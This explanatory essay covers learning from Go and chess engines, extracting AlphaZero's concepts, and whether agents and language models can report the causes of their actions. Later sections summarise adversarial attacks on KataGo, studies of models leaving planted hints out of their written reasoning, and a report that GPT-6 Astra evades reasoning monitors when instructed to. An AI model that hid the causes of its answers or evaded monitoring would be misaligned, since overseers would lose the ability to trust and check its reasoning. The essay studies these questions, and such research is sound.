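Some players get more than answers from engines. Morse starts with a theory, for example that adding a certain exchange of moves will improve the score by half a point, and tests it on KataGo. If the estimate instead falls by three points, he looks for a reason, revises the theory and tests it again. Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* recommends reviewing a game without the engine first, and trying to learn what kinds of whole-board position suit a particular local sequence.

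Morse changes one thing and checks whether the result changes as his theory predicts, much like moving the coin in the corridor. A theory that keeps predicting KataGo's estimates in new positions explains something, because a player can use it to judge when a move is good. It may still misdescribe how KataGo's network reaches those estimates, just as a decision tree can match a network's moves for different reasons. This matters less for playing better Go than for understanding why KataGo chose a move.

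Learning from a Go engine depends on knowing which questions to ask. Morse finds that weaker players often use KataGo to check whether a move was right or wrong and become too confident in the answer. For stronger players, an engine can partly replace expert opponents and teachers. Morse says he would once have had to go to Asia to find them. Digital Watch reports a similar benefit for women, whom elite training groups had largely excluded. Several women have now reached the finals of major international tournaments.

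### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with a two-stone handicap in his favour, to mark ten years since Lee's match. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that Shin chose two stones because people can't beat AI in an even game and he thought three would make him the favourite.

KataGo also had less time than Shin Jin-seo. It had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during its opponent's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. Morse believes KataGo also played without the handicap-game setting that makes it take more risks to catch up.

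International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the results. The handicap was worth about 18.5 points, so the final margins also show roughly how much KataGo gained during each game:

| Game | Result | Points gained by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation, about 29 points ahead | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 4.5 points | about 14 |
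| 21 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points | about 7 |

KataGo gained points in every game. Shin Jin-seo won twice because it gained less than his starting advantage.

The games contain evidence for both sides of the memorisation dispute. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner. Shin Jin-seo thought it was about a one-point mistake, but said afterwards that it had made a month of preparation useless. He had prepared for particular openings, and even an inferior move could lead to a position he hadn't studied.

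In the second game he deliberately relied on memory. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that after KataGo invaded the 3-3 point, he chose the flying knife and played the whole sequence without an error. This left KataGo less room to catch up. According to Morse, he had learned the answers from KataGo beforehand.

But by move 102 of that game, Shin Jin-seo was in a position he couldn't have memorised. He cut a large white group in two, although KataGo calculated that fighting would lower his chance of winning. He had planned to avoid fighting, but saw that he had enough time to work out the consequences. He won the fight and kept his lead.

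According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, believes that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI. He may be right, but we can't check, because no professional from 2016 played this version of KataGo under the same rules. Shin Jin-seo is also not representative of professionals in general. Morse says FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals with the same handicap, though each side has only a minute per move.

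The result may partly reflect what Shin Jin-seo learned about KataGo rather than about Go. Before the match, he said that he couldn't win a single two-stone game when he began training against a similar engine, but that he won more as he prepared. International Business Times instead reports that he had never beaten such an engine. After the match, he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

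### Winning is not the same as playing correctly

Go is unsolved, meaning nobody has calculated the result of perfect play by both sides and the moves needed to achieve it. Lantz suggests that this calculation may be beyond any physically possible computer. Nobody can therefore check most of KataGo's evaluations against the truth, and the studies of professional play measure how far players' moves are from an engine's choices, not from perfect moves.

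Morse estimates that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points, and perhaps by no more than seven or eight. His main reason is that the best engines can barely beat each other. This is weak evidence, because engines that share the same faults would rarely exploit them in each other.

In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported one such fault in KataGo after training a program specifically to beat it. To exploit this cyclic-group weakness, a player lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, though an amateur can see the danger by counting the ring's liberties.

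They didn't test AlphaGo, although an interview question in Lantz's article implies that they did. AlphaGo's networks may have had the same weakness, but its published games wouldn't show it if no opponent tried the attack.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Morse says the familiar version of the attack no longer works, and that Shin Jin-seo didn't use it in the match. When Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences in 2024, however, newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other forms of the cyclic attack. KataGo has changed since then, so we can't tell from those tests how the 2026 version would do against a new attacker. Morse expects that many other weaknesses remain, and that most will be harder for people to recognise.

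A program can beat a very strong Go engine without being good at Go in general. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an attacking program that won 54% of its games against a version of KataGo ranked among the world's top 20 players. The attacking program lost to a person who had never played Go before joining the research project. KataGo's wins against professionals are excellent evidence that it usually chooses better moves than they do, but they don't guarantee that its judgement of any particular position is right.

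Players who copy an engine also copy its mistakes. Morse says that Shin Jin-seo, in commentaries on his own championship games, sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendation as an error and gives the move he thinks is correct. If he is right, he understands those positions better than KataGo does, but a quality score based on KataGo's win rates would count his move as a mistake.

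## Whether a network's knowledge can be extracted and taught

Players who study with KataGo have to work out for themselves why its moves are good. Some researchers have tried to find concepts inside a network and teach them to people. Most of this work is on chess, where programmers have written formulas for many human concepts.

A simple example is the bishop pair. One of a player's bishops moves only on light squares and the other only on dark ones, so a player who keeps both can attack squares of either colour. Someone who claims that a network has this concept, or that others can get it from the network, could mean four different things:

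| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network encodes the concept | A probe can read it from the network's activations better than from the raw board or from a network with random weights |
| The network uses it | Altering the activations that represent it changes the network's moves or evaluations |
| Another network can learn it | A weaker network that trains on examples of it improves in new positions, and improves more than one that trains on other examples |
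| A person can learn it | People who study examples of it improve in new positions, and improve more than people who study other examples |

A network can encode a concept without using it. For example, the corridor agent that always steps right might still pass the coin's position through its layers. Teaching a concept also depends only partly on whether the network encodes it. A student could learn to value the bishop pair from games in which a program tended to keep both bishops, even if the program's network had no representation of the pair.

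### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its network. They wrote in their 2021 preprint that this matters because people will have trouble understanding even a faithful explanation of a strong network's decisions if its representations are nothing like human concepts.

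The team defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. For the bishop pair, the number is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from the evaluation formulas of the engine Stockfish 8, such as its scores for king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 of their own. They then trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict each number from AlphaZero's activations. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training to see where and when each concept appeared.

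For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Accuracy often stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first 10 of the 20 layers and then levelled off.

Stockfish's score for threats, unlike some other concepts, did not keep getting easier to read from AlphaZero's activations. The match improved at first, then weakened as the program became stronger. The network may have switched to a different way of assessing threats. The probes' errors also suggest that it doesn't simply reproduce Stockfish's formulas. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search,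 but AlphaZero's network seems to account for some of them before searching.

#### Does AlphaZero use these concepts?

To connect the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value estimate from a weighted sum of concept scores:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept's score, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the team used only the differences in the number of each piece, the weights came close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Among broader concepts, material (the total worth of the pieces) and space gained weight first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility.

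Stockfish's "imbalance" score shows why evidence that a network encodes a concept isn't enough to show that the network uses it. Probes could recover the score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer, and the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value estimate.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a large weight shows only a correlation, but the program's play gave them some evidence that AlphaZero used these concepts. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely, which the version from 32,000 steps exploited, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety. This is roughly the order in which the weights appeared. To test directly whether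 AlphaZero used the concepts, the team would have had to alter the activations.

### Go terms in players' comments

Many Go concepts are too vague to write as formulas. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' written comments instead. Their data came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. The data included 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments.

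The team picked the 30 Go terms that appeared most often and trained probes to predict, from a network's activations for a position, whether the comment on that position contained each term. They tested two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a fairly strong amateur. The other came from ELF OpenGo, an engine whose prototype had beaten top professionals.

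Each probe's score is how often it gives a higher rating to a random position whose comment used the word than to one whose comment didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
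| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, and the later layers usually gave the best predictions. Simple patterns that a program can detect by rule, such as four stones in a row, were easiest to read from the early layers. Probes for those patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 on the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for Go terms. Part of the gap comes from the comments, since reviewers often discuss moves that nobody played and leave out what both players can see.

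Predicting that a reviewer will write "joseki" is also easier than recognising a joseki. Reviewers mostly use the word early in the game, so a probe could score well by detecting a nearly empty board. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "cut". Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between "opponents" and Go concepts.

The scores for the two networks were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), although one network was far stronger. This vocabulary therefore captures hardly any of what makes ELF OpenGo better than an amateur. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses the concepts. They point to a study of the board game Hex by Jessica Forde and colleagues that probed for concepts and also tested whether an agent's play reflected them.

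### Searching for concepts that people lack

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers already know to look for. McGrath and colleagues suspected that they had missed much of what AlphaZero's later layers do, and ended their paper by asking whether people could learn something new from the network. Several of them took up this question with Lisa Schut in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which was released as a preprint in 2023 before its journal publication.

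They first looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain anything human games don't. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. Greater variety on the board doesn't explain the difference, because the raw positions from AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied than those from human games. However, the extra directions may not correspond to concepts that anyone could use.

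#### From search lines to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its matching number and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

They distinguish static concepts, which are present in a single position, from dynamic ones, which show up over a sequence of moves. The bishop pair is static. To find its vector, one would collect positions known to contain it and require the vector to give each a score of at least zero. The team used static concepts only to check the method. For new concepts nobody has labelled examples, so they used AlphaZero's search to supply the contrast:

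1. Take positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. These probably involve something the program learned late.
2. Run the search, and record the line it prefers and a line it rated lower or visited less. Skip pairs that the search rated about equally.
3. Run every position in both lines through the network and record the activations.
4. Look for a vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Among all such vectors, choose the one whose numbers have the smallest total size.

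In symbols, the last step is

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺(t) holds the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) holds those of the rejected line. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. Keeping the total size of v's entries small pushes most of them to zero, which leaves out activations that don't matter.

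Suppose a layer has three activations and the lines are two positions long. The preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 2), and the rejected line gives (2, 1, 3) and then (3, 2, 1). We also require a minimum difference in score, say 1, because a vector of zeros would otherwise meet every condition. The smallest solution is (0, 0.5, 0), which scores the preferred line higher by 2 at the first step and by 1 at the second. Its weights are zero for the first activation, which is the same in both lines, and for the third, which is higher in the rejected line at the first step and lower at the second.

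The team also used rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line a move or two later. Each of these lines adds conditions, so fewer vectors fit by accident. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that the preferred line avoids, as when a plan prevents the loss of a piece.

The method finds a vector that distinguishes the preferred line, but this may not be why AlphaZero preferred it. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so some vector will nearly always satisfy a much smaller number of conditions, whether or not it represents anything that applies to other positions. Schut and colleagues tested the effect of strengthening a concept in the network, but only for themes that people had already labelled. The evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban agent's plans.

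#### Filters for teachability and novelty

To remove useless vectors, the team tested whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the vector also scored the preferred line above a rejected one. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

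Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved far more on unseen prototypes than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They learned as much from fifty passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But these students also improved more on the random positions, so the prototypes may have been better teaching material regardless of the concept they shared. Training some students on the prototypes of a different concept would have separated this effect from that of learning the concept.

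The second filter was for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

"Novel" here means that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, so a grandmaster might already know a "novel" idea but rarely get the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, but say it can still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces.

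### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one example position, Black's king is exposed and White's queen and rooks are lined up against it. Schut and colleagues expect most players to continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to the team it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

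The study had three phases. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, 13 across the group, and saw 36 to 48 puzzles across the three phases.

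| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, but 7 of 15 is 9 points higher than 6 of 16.)

#### How strong is the evidence?

All four grandmasters improved. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, this would happen by luck one time in 16. Schut and colleagues instead compare results by concept. The grandmasters did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far this average might be off by chance. That is too small, because with eight gains, two losses and an average of 0.85, the standard error can't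 be below about 0.32. At 0.32 the gain would still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper states. The calculation also treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people.

There was no control group, so something other than the concepts may have caused the gain. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, one test could easily have been harder. They also consider whether the grandmasters had just learned to expect strange moves. After seeing AlphaZero retreat its queen in the middle of an attack, a player might look longer at quiet moves in every later puzzle. The team replies that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas routinely. This is a fair point, but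 the first grandmaster solved none of the first 12 puzzles, so a hint about what kind of move to look for could have raised that score.

Another difficulty is that the team used AlphaZero's choices as the answer key. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times and examined its preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening where many players consider two replies by Black equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. These strong preferences seem to be accidents of training. If some puzzles had more than one good answer, a grandmaster could have gained points by learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. This can't have happened in positions like the one with Qc1, if the team is right that only one plan works there.

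A better experiment would give some players the prototypes of one concept and others an equal number of surprising AlphaZero moves chosen without the vectors, then test both groups on the same new puzzles. The team used the vectors only to choose the positions, and the grandmasters never saw them, so this comparison would show whether the vectors helped.

### Explanatory content or a better eye?

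A player could improve on new puzzles by understanding why a kind of move works, or by learning to recognize positions where AlphaZero would play it. The player would gain explanatory content, which includes a reason as well as a move, only in the first case.

The continuations contain some reasons. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour helps only later in AlphaZero's line, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and the advanced pawn has weakened the protection around Black's king. The team writes that White is better after the sacrifice if that pawn is on h6, but lost if it is not. This is a good contrastive explanation of why the bishop should go to g5 first, and a player can check it on the board.

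That reason applies to only one position, though. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice much later. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, and said the queen move was useful because it stopped a knight move, protected a pawn and supported the later sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what the two puzzles have in common that makes them a single concept. They found that the concept was related to the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces, but these are too general to show a player when to apply it.

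Schut and colleagues believe the grandmasters' comments indicate that the players understood AlphaZero's plans, and they suggest that the players learned to apply the concepts. They also call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one. The comments show that strong players could make sense of individual plans once they had seen them, but not that the players had found the idea connecting the puzzles. The scores could be explained just as well if the players had simply become better at spotting good moves.

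Near misses could help distinguish the two. Researchers could change a detail that the supposed reason depends on, such as Black's ability to push the pawn to h6, and check whether AlphaZero still plays the bishop move. A player who understood the reason should notice that it no longer applied. Researchers could also ask the grandmasters to explain the concept to other strong players, who would then attempt the puzzles without seeing any examples.

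#### Putting the knowledge into words

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid having to describe the concepts. They argue that any description would resemble existing ideas, because those are the ideas our words express, and that a truly new concept might need a new word. Go players did something similar with terms such as "sente", which roughly means having the initiative. Beginners learn the concept from examples long before they can define it.

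More recent work has trained language systems to explain games directly. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) presents LLAMIA, a system that comments on single moves and on whole games of more than 30 moves. A language model grades the text for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and these grades are also the reward in training. This should produce readable commentary, but a comment could score well on all four without helping anyone find a better move. The grandmaster study's test, in which people solve new positions before and after being taught, would better measure whether the commentary teaches anything.

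#### Repeating the study, and trying it in Go

Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code or the games used in their study because both are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the search for concepts exactly. Those researchers could instead run the method on Leela Chess Zero, which is open source. The teaching study would be easier to repeat because the team published all the puzzles it used.

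The team gives move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, but tested its method only on chess. KataGo would be a natural choice for testing it on Go, since its networks are public and its search produces both preferred and rejected lines. Teaching the knowledge might be harder than extracting it. In the bishop puzzle, a player can follow the line and see what the pawn on h6 changes. But Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think a Go engine's advantage more often lies in how it evaluates the whole board, so a continuation from move 37 might end in a position that is slightly better for Black for reasons no easier to see than before. To teach the idea behind the move, researchers would need positions that share it, including some where the shoulder hit on the fifth line is a mistake, and professionals who could learn to tell those from the rest.

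## Whether a learned policy can report the causes of its actions

Researchers could avoid much of the work of extracting a network's knowledge if an agent could report what caused its actions. They can fairly easily train a network to produce sentences about its moves, but making those sentences depend on what produced the moves is much harder.

### When a report gives causes

Suppose each of the two corridor agents has a second output that prints a sentence after every step. Both print "I stepped right because the coin is on the right." This is true of the agent that looks for the coin and false of the agent that always steps right. A report gives the causes of an action if:

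1. it depends on the same internal factors that produced the action,
2. it changes when someone changes those factors, and
3. it stays the same when someone changes factors that played no part.

If a researcher changes the coin's position in the coin-seeking agent's internal state to square 2, the agent steps left from square 4, although the real coin is still to its right. A causal report would now mention a coin on the left, which explains why the agent moved even though it misdescribes the corridor. A sentence generator that used only the screen as input would still mention a coin on the right. If the researcher instead changes the wall's colour in the agent's internal state, neither the agent's step nor the causal report should change.

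It is hardest to check that the report and the action depend on the same factor. A network might hold two copies of the coin's position, one that affects the action and one that affects the report. The copies would normally agree, so the report would be accurate even though it didn't depend on the copy that affected the action.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets similar conditions for a language model's reports about its internal state. The report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training. The state must also influence the report from within the network, because a model that infers its state from its own earlier output has no more information than an observer reading that output. Finally, the network must represent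 that it is in that state, rather than just tend to produce a related word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this condition.

People often fail such tests too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes. Sincerity and confidence are therefore poor evidence that a report gives the real causes, and an agent that explained itself as people do might still not give the causes of its actions.

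### Learning to talk like a Frogger player

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a network to talk about moves in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river of floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 pairs of an action and a spoken reason. They used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any situation in the game, then trained a translation network on the sentences it generated.

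On examples held back from training, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched in only 17% to 20%. But the network's input was the board before the move, the move and the board afterwards, with none of the values that an agent might have used to choose. So two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same sentence. The sentence could also mention something that happened only after the move.

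The team then showed 53 people videos of three robots that acted identically. One gave reasons in the style of the players, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction. Since the robots acted identically, the difference in rankings must have come from what they displayed. The participants couldn't tell whether the stated reasons had caused the robot's actions, so their approval couldn't depend on that.

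Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with players' own words. The game paused after every move so that the player could explain it, and 60 players provided more than 2,000 examples. The team trained one network on a seven-by-seven window around the frog and another on the whole board. They then asked 65 people to compare the two networks' sentences:

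| Question | Preferred the window version | Preferred the whole-board version |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Ehsan and colleagues had chosen the smaller window because a Q-learning agent can play Frogger well with a limited view. A log outside that view can't be a cause of such an agent's move, but the whole-board network's explanations could still mention it. Participants preferred these explanations because they seemed to consider the entire picture and think ahead, but they could also more easily be false.

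In another of their studies, 128 people watched moves made by human players and rated, among other things, whether a sentence helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did". People could therefore feel that they understood an agent's reasons even when a human had chosen the move.

Ehsan and colleagues write that their rationales need not reveal the true decision process, and offer them as quick explanations for people without technical knowledge. Someone working next to a robot may find such explanations useful. But even the training data may not contain causes, since Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to doubt that the players' spoken reasons caused their actions.

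#### Commentary and instructions

The game commentary system LLAMIA has a similar limitation, because a comment can earn high grades in training without identifying what produced the move.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by making words one of the causes. Saulières lists four works on agents that divide a task into subtasks and label their policies with readable symbols or plain-language descriptions. In such an agent, a high-level policy might choose "fetch the key" and a low-level policy would then choose the steps. If the low-level policy acts on the instruction, the instruction is a cause of the steps. A researcher can check this by replacing the instruction with "open the chest" and seeing whether the agent goes somewhere else. The instruction still doesn't explain why the high-level policy chose to fetch the key.

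### Language models that reason in writing

A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer, much as the instruction to fetch a key can influence an agent's actions, because the text becomes input for what the model writes next. But the reasoning can also omit something that determined the answer.

#### The hint test

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used planted hints to look for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test works as follows:

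1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the options.
3. If the answer changes to that option, check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the model acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 40 cases, an acknowledgement rate of 30%. A few answers might have changed without the hint because language models choose their words partly at random, so researchers need repeated runs to be sure that the hint mattered.

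*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. It also describes an earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which the first option was the correct answer to every example question in the prompt. The models picked up the pattern but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their answers.

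How often a model acknowledges a hint depends on the hint as well as the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because harmful hints conflict with the rest of the reasoning and so need a comment, while helpful ones don't. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so these figures may not hold for current models.

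The hint test is good at finding omissions because the experimenter knows one cause in advance, but it gives much less information about causes that nobody planted. Even if a model's explanations included every hint, they might omit a habit it acquired in training.

#### Can written reasoning be necessary?

A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer, even if that reasoning is incomplete. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before producing the next fragment of text. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from there, which makes the written result a cause of the answer.

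Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much language models' answers depend on the reasoning they write first. The researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. The benefit of written reasoning didn't seem to come only from the extra computation or from the exact wording, which supports the view that its content sometimes matters. On most of the tasks, however, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning, perhaps because they needed it less.

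These tests can be difficult to interpret. If a model gives the right answer after someone adds a mistake to its written reasoning, it may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's broader criticism that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside.

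Reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can still omit a cause of that answer. A hint might lead a model to argue for option B, and the argument might then lead it to choose B. Every sentence of the argument would help cause the answer, but a reader wouldn't learn that the model wrote it because of the hint.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect unwanted behaviour by reading the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring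 than of what it usually does.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, but OpenAI inferred this from its own tests and did not directly measure that need.

The limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down may also change. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a network can reuse the same layers several times before it produces a word. A network that can do more steps internally needs to write fewer of them down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow how models reason.

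### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Researchers have also asked whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about its internal processing that an outside observer can't reliably get from its behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether they would continue the sequence "1, 4, 6" with an even or an odd number. If asked to predict the answer itself, a model could just respond to the original question. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing.

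Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's average accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could have come from facts about GPT-4o that any model could learn. To check, the team trained pairs of models to predict the same model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o had trained on just as many examples of it. When the team altered a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match. But models failed on tasks that required predicting a long output, such as a story.

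Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by internally working out its answer and then reporting a property of that answer. The corridor agent that always steps right could do the same, correctly predicting "right" on every square without having any information about why it steps right.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes an even simpler route to self-prediction. Researchers fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-8B to start its answers with arbitrary words from a list of 50. Afterwards, it could often predict its own first or second word, although its training included no questions about those words. The paper attributes this to a link between a prompt and its learned answer, which the model uses again when someone asks about that answer.

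Other comparisons find no advantage for a model reporting on itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites work by Song and colleagues (2025) in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Models may therefore have privileged access to some facts about themselves but not others.

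### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's experiments test reports about internal states more directly, because the experimenter creates the state. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then planted the concept by adding the resulting pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

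A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, noticed the injection, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept's word. The last condition ruled out cases where the model first wrote a word such as "ocean" and then inferred from its own output that something was unusual. At the best layer and strength, the language model Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought.

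Lindsey ran further checks for simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injections make any "yes" more likely | Ask unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no" | No increase in "yes" |
| The model says "yes" so that it can talk about the concept | Invite it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | It still detected 18% of injections |
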